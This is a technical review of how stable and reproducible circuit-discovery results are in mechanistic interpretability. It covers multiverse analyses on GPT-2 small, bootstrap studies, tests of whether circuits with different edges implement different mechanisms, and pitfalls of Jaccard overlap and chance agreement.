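A statistical test can help to separate real effects from noise. Testing each edge at the usual 5% level would admit about 1,600 of GPT-2 small's edges even if none had any effect, so the analyst has to correct for the number of tests. The larger problem is that, with enough sentences, even an effect too small to matter becomes significant, so the circuit grows with the dataset although the model stays the same. Zhang and Nanda's rule of two standard deviations avoids this by comparing each head with the others, but then whether a head counts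 as part of the circuit depends on which other heads the model has. Neither method can detect A or B in max(A, B), because their individual effects are exactly zero.

Parekh's consensus rule adapts a statistical method called stability selection, which repeats an analysis on random subsets of the data and can limit the rate of false discoveries under certain assumptions. His version varies hand-picked settings instead, so he says it has no such guarantee.

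A network without the behaviour could provide another baseline. Conmy and colleagues reran their searches on trained models whose weights they had shuffled, to check whether the algorithms would find circuits where none existed. With zero ablation, two of the three algorithms could still improve their scores on the shuffled networks, which suggests that they can select parts that play no real role. An analyst could set the threshold just high enough that the search finds nothing in the shuffled model, but shuffling also changes the size of the effects, so a threshold that suits one network may not suit the other.

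A loss budget is easier to justify, because someone who plans to use the circuit can say how much error they can accept. The thresholds of 85% in Hanna and colleagues and 95% in Korznikov and colleagues are conventions, but an auditor could derive a figure from the harm a wrong prediction would do. The budget would have to apply to the total loss, which ACDC's τ doesn't control, and to individual sentences as well as the average. It would also have to count it as an error when the circuit does better than the model.

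Even a well-chosen budget doesn't identify a single circuit. Hanna and colleagues suspect that finding the best set of connected edges from their scores is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm could do it efficiently for large graphs. Analysts therefore rely on searches that may miss the best set. The smallest circuit also doesn't necessarily contain the essential parts. Chen and colleagues found an IOI circuit in GPT-2 with only three edges, but when they excluded any one of them, their search still found other circuits that performed well.

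## Varying all the choices at once

The comparisons so far changed one or two choices and held the others fixed. Two analysts working independently may differ in all of them, and the effects of separate choices don't simply add up. Running every combination of reasonable choices and comparing the results can show how much the two analysts' circuits could differ. Each combination is called a specification. Psychologists, who have the same problem with statistical analyses, call this method a multiverse analysis.

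### One task, 15,840 specifications

In August 2026, Mahale varied all the choices at once for GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation on how a system reaches its decisions, and circuits are an obvious source of evidence. Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same statement.

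The study varied seven choices in combination, including the metric, the ablation, the corrupted inputs and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale pre-registered the study by publishing the plan before running it, so the selection of options could not depend on the results. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement giving the band of layers where the behaviour was located and the circuit's size class.

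Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 yielded a circuit. The most common resulting statement, from 41.1% of these, attributes the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common, from 28.5%, to late layers. The median pair of circuits has a Jaccard overlap of 0.04, and the circuits agree on individual sentences barely more often than chance.

Mahale's main result is the flip rate, the share of pairs of specifications whose statements differ. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications give statement $c$, it is approximately

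$$F = 1 - \sum_c \left(\frac{n_c}{N}\right)^2$$

The flip rate was 73.2%, so two randomly chosen specifications produced the same statement 26.8% of the time. The two most common statements, produced by 41.1% and 28.5% of specifications, account for nearly all of that agreement (0.411² + 0.285² = 0.25). The other 30.4% of specifications must have produced at least five other statements, because the agreement rate would be higher if they had produced fewer.

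### Which choice matters for what

Fixing the metric lowers the flip rate more than fixing any other single choice, but only to 59.4%. If a regulator prescribed only the metric, most pairs of analysts would still file different statements.

Circuit size depends mainly on two other choices, the ablation and the corruption. They interact, so the effect of one depends on the other, and this interaction explains 78.8% of the variance in size. For example, changing the corrupted inputs might leave a circuit at 50 edges under one ablation but enlarge it from 50 to 5,000 under another. Fixing only one of the two choices may therefore do little to standardise the size. Some interaction is to be expected, because resampling takes activations from the corrupted input, while zero ablation does not use that input.

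### How much of the disagreement is about size

Mahale's circuits have one of ten sizes, from 10 edges to 10,000. A third of them have 10 edges and more than a quarter have 10,000. Such differences put a ceiling on the overlap. If circuit $A$ is no larger than circuit $B$, they can share at most $|A|$ edges, and together they contain at least $|B|$, so

$$J(A, B) \le \frac{|A|}{|B|}$$

A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can overlap by at most 0.001, even if the large one contains all of the small one. In about 47% of all pairs in the study, one circuit is at least 25 times the size of the other, which caps the overlap at 0.04. The median would have been close to 0.04 almost regardless of what the searches found, so it is poor evidence that different analysts find unrelated parts of the network.

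Size also affects the flip rate, partly because the statement itself includes a size class. The flip rate is 27.5% among pairs of circuits of the same size and works out to about 85% among pairs of different sizes. Fixing the size therefore lowers the flip rate far more than fixing the metric does, but size is a result of the analysis, not one of the seven choices.

Mahale compared these figures with random circuits of the same sizes, which had a flip rate of 42.3%. Both averages hide a good deal of variation:

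| Edges | Circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Discovered circuits of up to 200 edges agree more than random ones, so the searches find something about the model that stays the same when the settings change. From 500 to 2,000 edges, random circuits agree more. A random selection of 1,000 edges is probably spread over the layers in much the same way every time, and it always leads to the same statement, while discovered circuits still concentrate in different places.

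The 27.5% flip rate also makes small circuits look more stable than they are. More than a third of the same-size pairs are two 10,000-edge circuits, and these pairs never flip. Without the two largest sizes, the flip rate is about 45% for discovered circuits and 70% for random ones. Even if two analysts agree on a circuit size small enough to read, they can expect a flip rate near 45%.

### The specifications that yielded nothing

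The other 8,279 specifications, 52.3% of the total, gave no usable circuit. Mahale had set the rule for discarding specifications in advance and did not repair any that failed. This prevented selective repairs, but failure rates differed between metrics, so some metrics make up a larger share of the remaining specifications than of the planned ones.

Such an imbalance can move the flip rate in either direction. Suppose one metric always leads to "early layers" and another always to "late layers", with 100 specifications each. If all of them survive, half of the pairs disagree. If 80 survive under the first metric and 20 under the second, the flip rate drops to 32% and 80% of the surviving specifications favor "early layers", although neither metric has become more reliable. Mahale reports the imbalance without adjusting for it. The 73.2% figure therefore describes this set of surviving specifications,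 and a different mix of metrics could give a different figure.

One of the software's seven documented discovery objectives did not run on IOI, the software's own standard example. The software also doesn't offer optimal ablation, so the study leaves it out. If most specifications with optimal ablation gave the most common statement, adding them would lower the measured flip rate. The rate therefore isn't necessarily a lower bound for the field's full range of defensible choices, although Mahale concludes that it is.

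The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale has pre-registered a replication with 924 combinations on Pythia-160M, which has a different architecture, but the paper reports no results from it. A larger model has more layers and edges on which results could differ, but its circuit might also be more clearly separated.

### When a statement is stable enough to file

Mahale proposes a criterion for filing a statement, based on the share of specifications that support the commonest one:

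$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}$$

An analyst may report the statement at tolerance $\alpha$ if $\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$. At a tolerance of 10%, at least nine in ten specifications must agree. In Mahale's study $\pi^*$ was 0.411, so an analyst could report "early layers" only at a tolerance of 59% or more.

The analyst has to list the choices that a competent colleague could defend, with a citation for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. The program can't be a language model, because the same circuit must always give the same statement. The analyst also reports how many specifications failed under each option. The proposal's main attraction is that a regulator can apply it without deciding which ablation or metric is correct.

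A statement can pass the criterion without being informative, because the criterion tests only whether it is stable. Random circuits of 1,000 edges or more would pass at any tolerance, since they all give the same statement. So would a vague enough statement, such as that the behaviour involves several layers. An analyst could also raise $\pi^*$ by declaring a narrow range of choices. Requiring a comparison with random circuits of the same size would catch the first problem, and the citations make a narrow range easier to challenge.

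### Circuit discovery as estimation

Mahale's grid shows how much the answer moves but not why. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, approach the same problem by treating a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. Let $S(e, x, x')$ be the effect of ablating edge $e$ for a clean input $x$ and a corrupted input $x'$. What the analyst wants is the average effect over all pairs of the relevant kind,

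$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x, x') \sim D}\left[S(e, x, x')\right]$$

but a finite dataset gives only an estimate of it. A selection rule then turns the estimates into a circuit.

For a single pair of inputs, the analyst can compute an edge's effect exactly by running the model. Méloux and colleagues did this for every edge of GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across sentences was often about half its mean. With EAP, the fast gradient approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds a lot of variation.

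Averaging over sentences reduces this variation, but if an edge's mean effect is close to the cut-off, the remaining variation can decide whether the edge is included. Suppose an edge has a mean effect of 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across sentences, and the cut-off is 0.090. The average over 100 sentences has a standard error of 0.05 / √100 = 0.005, so the mean effect is two standard errors above the cut-off and about 98% of samples of 100 sentences would include the edge. If the cut-off is 0.099, only about 58% would.

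When many edges score close to the cut-off, two analysts can get different circuits even if both estimate every score quite accurately. For example, if a circuit has 20 edges, 10 of them may always qualify while the other 10 come at random from a group of 20 near-ties. Two such circuits share 15 edges on average and have about 25 distinct edges between them, an overlap of 0.6.

To measure the effect in practice, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original one, with some sentences repeated and others missing, and searched for a circuit using each. They also searched using newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement. They measured a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the model's.

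The paper's averages cover different sets of experiments because there were no paraphrases for subject–verb agreement. The last two columns of the table average over the five model–task combinations that all three tests share.

| Change | Overlap, all | Error, all | Overlap, shared five | Error, shared five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
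| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Oddly, resampling the same sentences changed the circuit more than using new ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling while the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes of wording. But new datasets are samples too, and at equal size they should vary about as much as bootstrap samples. Something else seems to have differed between the tests, because on IOI, circuits in Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap test and on 15% with new datasets. The rows therefore don't separate sampling noise from the effect of the data.

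Many of these circuits were also very small. GPT-2 small's circuit for subject–verb agreement consisted of a single edge, so its overlap was 1.00 in every bootstrap comparison. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, most IOI circuits had fewer than ten edges and failed to match the model on about 70% of inputs. An analyst with any reasonable faithfulness target would have rejected them before checking their stability.

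### Changing the settings of one search

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the settings of the gradient search, such as the approximation, the replacement value and whether to combine scores by sum or by median. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they ran seven configurations on each task and compared the resulting circuits with the most central of the seven. On Greater-Than, one circuit's overlap with the central circuit was 0.086, or three shared edges between circuits of 10 and 28 edges. The two circuits had nearly identical errors, at 0.20 and 0.19. On IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared edge between circuits of six and nine edges.

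In some other cases, the difference in circuit size entirely explains the low overlap. In the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, one configuration produced an IOI circuit of 448 edges, while the central circuit had seven. Their overlap was 0.016, or 7/448, so the large circuit contained every edge of the small one.

The researchers found more agreement among 330 circuits in GPT-2 small, which they produced by varying several settings together. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits. About half of those 464 appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits, and the most common, from the second-to-last MLP to the output, appeared in 92%. The settings therefore mostly changed which edges the search chose from a small set. However, all the searches used one family of gradient methods, which limits how different the circuits could be.

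Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This criterion would need to account for circuit size, because a one-edge circuit and a circuit made of most of the model can both meet it without showing much about where the behaviour happens. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for finding and testing circuits, reports overlaps of 0.80–0.92 across three samples of data, for six models and two tasks. But it counts components instead of edges, and its circuits keep about 70% of them. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit has 371 of 528 components, and its overlap on IOI is 0.83. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.54.

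### Noise, data and question

When two analysts find different circuits, there are three possible sources of the difference. Write $q$ for the question the specification asks, which includes the ablation, the corruption and the metric. The measured score of an edge is then

$$\hat{\mu}_e = \mu_e(D, q) + \text{noise}$$

The noise comes from using a finite sample, so more data reduces it, but halving the standard error takes four times as many sentences. In the earlier example, an edge 0.001 above the cut-off would need about 10,000 sentences to be as secure as the edge 0.010 above it is with 100. Gradient estimates can also have a consistent bias, which more sentences don't remove. To avoid that bias, the analyst has to measure the effects exactly.

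A real difference between datasets changes $D$, and therefore the average the analyst is trying to estimate. Suppose an edge has an effect of 0.2 on sentences with one word order and no effect on sentences with another, and the cut-off is 0.08. In an even mixture, the average is 0.10, so the edge belongs to the circuit. If only 30% of sentences have the first order, the average falls to 0.06 and the edge is excluded. Even a million sentences from each mixture would give the same two results. The analyst can only report the mixture or search for a separate circuit on each kind of sentence.

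Changing the specification can alter $q$. For example, Méloux and colleagues varied the strength of Gaussian noise added to the input of GPT-2 small from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed, and their overlap was least consistent at a strength of about 0.2. Noise of a given strength shows which parts of the network transmit a disturbance of that size. These parts can differ between weak and strong noise, and more data would establish the difference more firmly.

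Even a comparison of algorithms can hide such a difference. Seth and colleagues compared the top 15 components from each of six algorithms with 15 heads from the IOI circuit published by Wang and colleagues. EAP and two of its variants matched nine or ten of the heads. Contextual decomposition matched none, although its circuit recovered the whole behaviour when the researchers set everything outside it to zero. Twelve of its 15 components were MLPs, which could not count as matches because Wang and colleagues had left all the MLPs running.

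An experiment can settle a claim about a circuit once the question is fixed. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, study the smallest set of components whose activations carry the answer. They copy a set's activations from one prompt into another and record how often the model gives the answer that belongs to the first prompt. If $\mu_S$ is this success rate for a set $S$, the circuit size at threshold $\tau$ is

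$$M_\tau = \min\{\,|S| : \mu_S > \tau\,\}$$

In language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, 223 claims about circuits and about how models refuse requests were registered, and 220 of them were certified with a limited risk of error. The number of interventions needed to certify a circuit claim grew with the inverse square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold, so halving the gap required about four times as many interventions.

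The number of heads needed still depended on the threshold. He and colleagues examined five models with GPT-2 small's architecture that differed only in their random seed. With their usual threshold for IOI, two heads were enough in all five. With a threshold of 0.95, some of the models needed three. Both results are exact for the 2,048 prompt pairs and the candidate heads in the experiment, so sampling noise cannot explain the change.

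Mahale's flip rate combines all three sources in unknown proportions, but changing the metric, ablation or corruption mostly changes the question being asked. Two specifications can therefore give "early layers" and "late layers" without contradicting each other. For example, zero ablation might reveal early heads that the model needs for any sentence, while resampling might reveal the late heads that determine which name it predicts. The flip rate measures how often a statement without its specification would mislead a reader who assumed a different one, not how often the statement is wrong.

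## Deciding whether two different circuits are different mechanisms

Two circuits can have few edges in common and still carry out the same computation. Suppose an attention head copies a name, which can reach the output directly or through a later MLP. One analyst's circuit may include the direct edge, while another's includes the two edges through the MLP. The circuits differ after that head, but the same head copies the name in both. Low overlap can therefore mean that the analysts found different mechanisms, or that they described one mechanism by different edges.

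A network may also contain several computations that give the same answers. For example, to report whether exactly one of two inputs is true, it can check that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. It can also check whether the first is true and the second false, or the reverse. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and three co-authors trained small MLPs on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, and exhaustively listed the valid explanations of each network. They found several circuits that reproduced a network without error, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. Because the search was exhaustive, a poor search algorithm can't explain the result. However, Chen and colleagues note that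 these networks and tasks are much simpler than language models and their tasks, and that the study defines circuits differently.

### One copying task with rare and common words

In June 2026, Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges do different things in language models. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model reads five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and should then predict the sixth. The words needn't make sense together, so the rule is the same for rare and common words. The 16 words in a sequence come from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, and words in the same band occur roughly equally often in the model's training text. A control condition mixes words from all four bands in their natural proportions. The researchers matched the bands for word length because rare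 words tend to be longer.

They searched for circuits with ACDC, using resample ablation, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they chose a threshold on the control condition and used it for every band. With three separately generated datasets for each of the five conditions, this gave 75 circuits. Every circuit did better than 100 random circuits of the same size, and the model almost never gave the right answer without that circuit.

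The average Jaccard overlap between circuits from different word-frequency bands ranged from 0.37 in the largest model to 0.76 in the smallest. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more, at 0.39 to 0.80. The difference is small but statistically reliable, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps. An analyst who compared only the edges might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

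If that were true, the edges that ACDC finds only for rare words should help mainly with rare words. Makou and colleagues took the core of edges found in all five conditions, added the edges specific to one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others. They call the ratio transfer efficiency:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}$$

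It is 1 if the edges help equally everywhere and 0 if they help only where ACDC found them.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain, own condition | Gain, other conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.304 | 0.282 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.450 | 0.434 | 96% |
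| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.756 | 0.733 | 97% |

Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the non-random edges do something useful for all the words.

In this test, every model's gain on the edges' own condition equals the whole difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit. This is puzzling because Makou and colleagues also report that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing once the circuit has the edges that three or more conditions share. Perhaps either group of edges is enough by itself. The test may also have added every edge outside the core, including many that several bands share, which would make it easier for the gains to carry over.

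Two other results don't depend on that test. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three extractions from the same band, but the circuits were about as accurate on one another's test data as on their own. Across all models, the ratio of the two accuracies was between 0.990 and 1.017.

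Whole circuits transferred less evenly between bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for common words. That is plausible, but it means the smaller circuits lack something the model needs for rare words, even if the missing part isn't a separate mechanism.

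The edges also helped their own condition slightly more than the others, by 0.016 to 0.029. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to resampling, because it disappears under zero ablation. But zero ablation destroys nearly all performance in the three largest models, where the gains were at most 0.004, too small to show a difference of that size. Only Pythia-160M allows a useful comparison, and there the edges helped their own condition and the others equally, by 0.127. Under mean ablation, transfer efficiency ranged from 66% to 96%, and the advantage in the three largest models grew to between 0.05 and 0.07. That advantage wasn't statistically significant, but these checks don't rule out that a small part of the circuit serves one band more than the others.

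The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. At the layer where this worked best, the four larger models gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same band made little difference. However, that layer was always in the last quarter of the network, where the model may already have retrieved the answer, so the experiment can't show whether earlier layers retrieved it in the same way across bands.

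Makou and colleagues read off a provisional prediction after each layer and found that it settled on the final answer later for rare words (78–90% of the way through the network) than for common ones (61–72%). The extracted circuits showed the same delay as the full models. Whether this counts as a different mechanism depends on whether a mechanism includes the layer at which each step happens.

To check that these tests can detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a token from earlier in the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised during training. In six of the models, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse, so the two rules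 clearly relied on different parts of the network.

The researchers then ran their whole procedure on the six models. The average overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency was −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore distinguish two mechanisms when they use different kinds of component. It might still fail to distinguish two mechanisms that use the same edges at different token positions, because ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all positions.

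A smaller replication with 75 circuits for subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Transfer efficiency was 94–99% across bands of matched word length. Only in Pythia-410M did circuits have a statistically significant advantage on their own band, and it was 0.019.

### Tests that keep edges outside the circuit

The accuracies above come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the circuit's edges and ablates all others. Many studies use a looser test that Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation. This test keeps every edge leaving a component if at least one of those edges is in the circuit.

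Source-level evaluation can add many edges to a circuit. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges: 396 to the inputs of later heads, 12 to MLPs and one to the output. If a circuit contains even one of these edges, source-level evaluation keeps all 409. In the extreme case, a circuit could contain one edge from each of the 156 heads and MLPs and one from the token vectors. It would have only 157 edges, or 0.5% of the graph, but would get a perfect score because source-level evaluation would run the entire model.

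Makou and colleagues measured how much source-level evaluation inflates the accuracy of the core, the set of edges that all five conditions share. In Pythia-1.4B, it raised the core's accuracy by 85 percentage points, from 0.12 at edge level. The increase was 22 points in Pythia-70M and in between for the other models. The complete circuits of the larger models have less room to improve because they already score well at edge level.

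Source-level evaluation can also hide a disagreement between circuits. If two circuits contain different edges from the same set of components, the test runs the same network for both and returns the same score. The matching score therefore doesn't show that the two circuits are equally faithful.

### Two IOI circuits with 96 shared edges

Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and looked at how the circuits changed. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for circuits with as little in common as possible. They first trained a mask with DiscoGP to find an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They then trained another with an added penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. If $R$ is the set of those edges, the penalty is

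$$\frac{\lambda_o}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

where $\lambda_o$ sets its weight and $\sigma(l_e)$ is again how far the switch for edge $e$ is turned on.

The two resulting circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Two circuits found from different random seeds without the penalty have an overlap of 18.5%. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated name on every test sentence. The researchers found similar pairs for a set of grammar tasks and for completing Python documentation, with overlaps of 5–11% and accuracies above 91%.

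Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges (1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491), so the IOI circuits share roughly twice as many as expected by chance. Their overlap in components is much higher, at 64%, so the circuits mostly use the same heads and MLPs but connect them differently.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model supports the task through many different mechanisms, all of them active in normal use. Their results show that each circuit is sufficient when all other edges are set to zero. But training a mask might uncover a computation that the model already performs, or it might build a new one from the model's parts. There are about $2^{7200}$ ways to choose 1,158 edges from 32,491, and training searches among them for one that favours the right name. Setting 96% of the edges to zero also puts the network in a state it never enters in normal use.

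One of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with the two circuits being independent mechanisms. Removing only the first circuit lowered the model's accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. The remaining model still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, so it should still have been able to do the task if the second circuit were an independent mechanism. Either both circuits depend on some of the 96 shared edges, or the second one works only when the rest of the network is ablated.

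There is evidence that a few shared edges account for much of the circuits' accuracy. The researchers trained 20 IOI circuits with the overlap penalty, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. These include the three-edge circuit, which runs from the token vectors to the first MLP, then to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. By itself, this circuit chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing its three edges from the penalised circuits lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%. Jaccard overlap counts every edge equally, so it gives these three no more weight than the hundreds that make little difference.

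The full model probably doesn't find the answer this way. The three edges form a single chain, so cutting any one of them breaks the circuit, but cutting any one in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Head 10.7 is also one of the negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit. In the three-edge circuit, its query and key receive no input, so it attends to every word equally. If it lowers the logits of the names it reads, it would lower "John" twice as much as "Mary", because "John" occurs twice. The three-edge circuit may therefore work by counting names, a mechanism the mask would have created by cutting the head off from its usual inputs.

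Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are dispensable. When they prohibited all three, the search couldn't find an accurate circuit for the full task. It succeeded after they split the sentences by the order of the names and searched for a separate circuit for each order. But this split makes the task easier, because the right answer is always the first name in the sentence for one order and always the second for the other. A circuit could solve either half by position alone, without detecting which name occurs twice.

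Two good controls would be to train the same masks on a network that can't do the task, such as one with random weights, and to train them to produce arbitrary wrong answers. If the masks succeeded in either case, their success on the real task would be weak evidence about the trained model. Chen and colleagues report neither control. The concern is realistic because some of Conmy and colleagues' searches improved their scores even on shuffled networks.

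A stricter training target also made the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI with several random seeds. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.06 when they trained only to predict the right name, and 0.34 when they trained to match the full model's probabilities for every token. They attribute the increase to edges that the full output requires but the task doesn't. Another possible reason is that the stricter target excludes circuits that choose the right name by a method the model doesn't use.

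Like trained masks, ACDC can produce different circuits for the same task. The researchers ran it repeatedly on IOI, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. With resampling, the circuits had 353 edges on average, of which 174 appeared in every run. With zero ablation, they had 2,195 edges on average, of which only 302 appeared in every run.

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that such variety is to be expected. They assume that each edge has a fixed effect on the output, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. They then divide the range of each output value into small bins. If there are more circuits than combinations of bins, at least two circuits must fall into the same combination and produce nearly the same output. For circuits with $s$ of $E$ edges, $b$ bins per value and $D$ output values over all the test sentences,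 this is certain if

$$\binom{E}{s} > b^D$$

The condition is hard to meet in practice. The proof uses a simplified graph with one edge for each head or MLP, so $E$ is 156 for GPT-2 small, and there are at most about $2^{152}$ circuits of any one size. With 100 bins per value, the guarantee covers only 22 values, or the logits of two names on each of 11 sentences. The counting argument also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, while the proof assumes that they agree with the full model.

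### Correcting agreement for chance

Mahale says the strongest objection to his study is that different circuits may do the same thing. To answer it, he checked whether his circuits got the same sentences right. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences.

Raw agreement of this kind can be misleading. Suppose two unrelated circuits are each right 90% of the time. Both will be right on 81% of sentences and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% by chance. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

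$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the two circuits agreed on 92% of sentences, kappa would be (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. A kappa of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Mahale's circuits have a kappa of 0.015, so they agree only slightly more than they would by chance. He concludes that they aren't interchangeable and can't be different descriptions of one mechanism.

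Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agree on 78–93% of examples in the four larger models. This agreement is not evidence that the circuits fail on the same examples. They are right 88–96% of the time on average, and circuits that accurate would agree on 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The case for a single mechanism therefore depends on the transfer results.

| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
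|---|---|---|
| Models | Four Pythia models, 160M–1.4B | GPT-2 small |
| What varied | Word frequency and dataset | Seven analytic choices |
| Edges per circuit | About 900–3,600 | 10–10,000 |
| Accuracy | 88–96% | 51–95%, rising with size |
| Raw agreement | 78–93% | 60% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 79–92% | 60% |

The two studies also compare very different circuits. Many of Mahale's have only 10 edges, and at the least accurate size, the circuits are right 51% of the time, about chance for a choice between two names. Two circuits with chance accuracy won't agree beyond chance, so their low kappa shows that neither reproduces the behaviour, not that they contain different mechanisms.

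Mahale's larger circuits are harder to dismiss because their accuracy reaches 95%, yet kappa is no higher than 0.047 at any size. However, these circuits make few errors, and many of those may be on sentences where the two names are nearly tied. Mahale's specifications also use different ablations, and the same set of edges could fail on different sentences under zero ablation and under resampling, so the ablation may account for some of the disagreement.

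To settle the matter, a study would have to compare circuits of similar size on the same model and task, with the same ablation, and exclude any that do the task poorly. It would also need to use inputs on which the circuits often fail, so that their errors are informative, or compare the logit difference on each sentence, which varies even when every answer is right. If circuits with different edges closely matched the full model on each sentence, that would support Makou and colleagues' view. If the circuits matched the model's average but deviated from the model on different sentences, the evidence would favor Mahale's view.

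### When overlap itself misleads

Overlap can also make circuits look more alike than they are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with circuits from a weight-sparse one, in which training held 75% of the weights at zero. For each circuit, they took the ten attention heads with the most connections through them. On proofs that both models solved, the two top tens had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten.

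But many heads had equal counts, and the program broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, so it tended to pick the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head on average, although the circuits and counts had not changed. The original abstract of *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, from July 2026, described the set of selected heads as stable, but the revised version omits that claim.

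The low overlap between the two models doesn't show that they use different methods, because heads are numbered arbitrarily and separately trained models could do the same thing with different heads. Sheng and Fu also compared groups of edges, where the overlap was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline that was more likely to select high-scoring groups. Repeated searches on a single model need a random baseline too. Their overlap was 0.78–0.80, while random selections of the same size had an overlap of 0.75–0.77 in the sparse model.

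Sheng and Fu obtained clearer evidence of a functional difference by ablating the components that differ between circuits. Some of their proofs require one logical rule, and others combine several. In the sparse model, the circuits for combined proofs contained components that weren't in the circuits for individual rules. Removing these components lowered accuracy on combined proofs from 97.5–100% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher, so the additional components matter for combining rules but not for applying one rule at a time.

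Hanna and colleagues warned in 2024 against relying on overlap, because a moderate overlap between the circuits for two tasks doesn't predict whether one circuit can do the other's task. A circuit with nine of the ten edges in a chain has an overlap of 0.9 with the whole chain, but it transmits nothing. Two circuits can also share half their edges, all in a part that handles grammar, but differ in the part that determines the answer.

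*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compares circuits for ten language and arithmetic tasks in five models of up to eight billion parameters. For each pair of tasks, it measures how much the two circuits overlap and how faithfully each circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on the other task. It repeats the comparison with three circuit boundaries: the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85.

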